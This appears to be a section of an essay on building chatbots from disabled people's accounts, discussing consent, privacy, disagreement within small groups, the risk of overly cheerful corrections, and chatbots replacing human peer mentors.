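Some accounts may not come from disabled people. When Johnson and colleagues recruited disabled people for focus groups, they received so many fraudulent responses that they began requiring participants to keep their cameras on. If an impostor got through, they discarded the whole group's data. A developer who offered money for written testimony would have the same problem, and chatbots make fake testimony easy to write.

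### Consent and privacy

A woman who describes her depression on a forum to get support has not necessarily agreed to let a company train a chatbot on her posts. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, discuss a similar problem with therapy transcripts. Companies often rely on terms of service that few users read, and people whose employer provides the therapy may have to accept the terms or go without care. Larrauri and colleagues argue that companies should ask for consent to training separately from consent to treatment, and that patients should help govern how companies use the data.

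Removing names only partly protects contributors' privacy. An account by a history teacher who uses a ventilator and lives in a small town could identify him to anyone who knows the area. Withdrawing an account is also difficult, because deleting the original text does not change a model already trained on it. Retrieval makes withdrawal easier, since the developer can remove an account from the archive and the program will stop finding it.

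Healthtalk's interviews are publicly available, but a company would presumably need Oxford's permission to train on them. The University of Edinburgh listed Healthtalk in 2024 under a license that ruled out commercial use and modified versions, and HEXI's website now reserves all rights. The company should also find out what the people interviewed agreed to, since many spoke to researchers long before chatbots were common.

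Asking for consent can make the sample less representative. In the example above, if half of the satisfied people and half of those in between agreed, but only a fifth of those in crisis did, the average among people who agreed would be 6.8 instead of 6.5. Survey weights could correct an error of that size, so the error is not a strong reason to skip consent.

Some patients would accept a less demanding system. In *Data, dialogue, and design*, Oyewusi, Vasquez Osorio and colleagues (2025) asked nine cancer survivors and caregivers about research that uses AI to analyze patients' records. Six preferred a national opt-out system, and three preferred to consent to each project. The group was tiny, and people may feel differently about a company using their personal story than about research on medical notes.

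### Disagreement and small groups

Disabled people who share a condition often disagree about how others should describe it. In Smith and colleagues' study, agreement about which sentences were ableist ranged from 0.18 for stories about reduced mobility to 0.40 for those about intellectual or learning disabilities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one story, a blind woman felt "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee filled the room. A third of participants found this ableist, partly because it implied low expectations of her quality of life.

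Following the majority is a reasonable default for some choices. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred "autistic person" to "person with autism". But a chatbot talking to someone in the other 13% can use that person's own term.

Averaging can also produce an answer that matches nobody's view. American and Indian ratings of "It's amazing how positive you are!" average about 3.5, well below one group's rating and well above the other's. For quality of life, a chatbot could report the spread as well as the average. It could say, for example, that most people with a condition rate their lives at 7 or above but about one in ten rates them below 4.

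For rare conditions, there may be too few accounts to show how much ratings vary. If ratings typically differ from the average by about 2 points, a random sample of 400 people gives an average that is accurate to within about 0.2 points, 95% of the time. With 25 people, the margin is about 0.8. A developer could combine similar conditions, but conditions that look alike to a doctor may be very different to live with. It may be better for the chatbot to report that only 25 people have answered. Some people cannot communicate, so recruiting more participants will not produce first-person accounts from them.

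### Replacing pessimism with cheer

A developer trying to correct gloomy answers may prefer to collect hopeful stories. The model could then idealize disabled people, as models did in the simulated posts Bombieri and colleagues studied. Some of the disabled people who read the notes on ableist language objected to similar softening. One participant in the mental health group wrote that "diluting it is ableist because it reduces the struggle" people go through.

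A good test of any correction therefore includes conditions in which people rate their lives poorly as well as ones in which they rate them well. Suppose people with one condition rate their lives at 7, and people with another, which causes constant pain, rate theirs at 4. A model estimates 5 for the first and 4 for the second. If a new instruction raises both estimates by 2 points, the first becomes correct and the second 2 points too high. A developer who tested only the first condition would think the instruction had worked.

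The archive should also include accounts from people who regret a treatment, or who still hate their disability after many years. A family deciding about a ventilator should be able to read those too.

### Accounts in place of jobs

A hospital with a chatbot trained on disabled people's stories might decide it no longer needs to employ disabled people as advisers or peer mentors. Some chatbots already aim to do part of that work. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built one that speaks as someone who has recovered from an eating disorder. They wanted to offer the benefits of a recovered mentor "without relying on recovered individuals".

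A chatbot mentor for people with eating disorders is worth testing because suitable human mentors are scarce and some mentors' own symptoms get worse when they help others. In a trial, 26 people with these disorders spent ten days with a chatbot that had the persona of someone who had recovered, and ten days with one that had no recovery story. The recovered persona created a stronger emotional bond, but feeling understood was not enough to make participants trust its advice. Many saw the two chatbots as complementary. The trial did not include human mentors, so it can't show that the chatbot could replace them.

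The recovery story was also invented, so any hope a user took from it was based on a recovery that never happened. A chatbot could offer hope based on something true by retrieving a real person's account, with permission.

Automation can spare disabled people some of the tedious work of correcting other people's language, which Smith and colleagues consider an unfair burden even when it is paid. But correcting sentences is different from deciding what a system should do. In *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues (2025) draw on their work on a health chatbot called MARVIN to recommend involving patients from the start, paying them fairly and giving them a share in decisions.

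An archive also lacks answers to questions that no interviewer thought to ask. If the man from the diving accident met someone with a similar injury, as the spinal cord injury guideline recommends, he could ask how to find a good night assistant, or what that person would do in his position.
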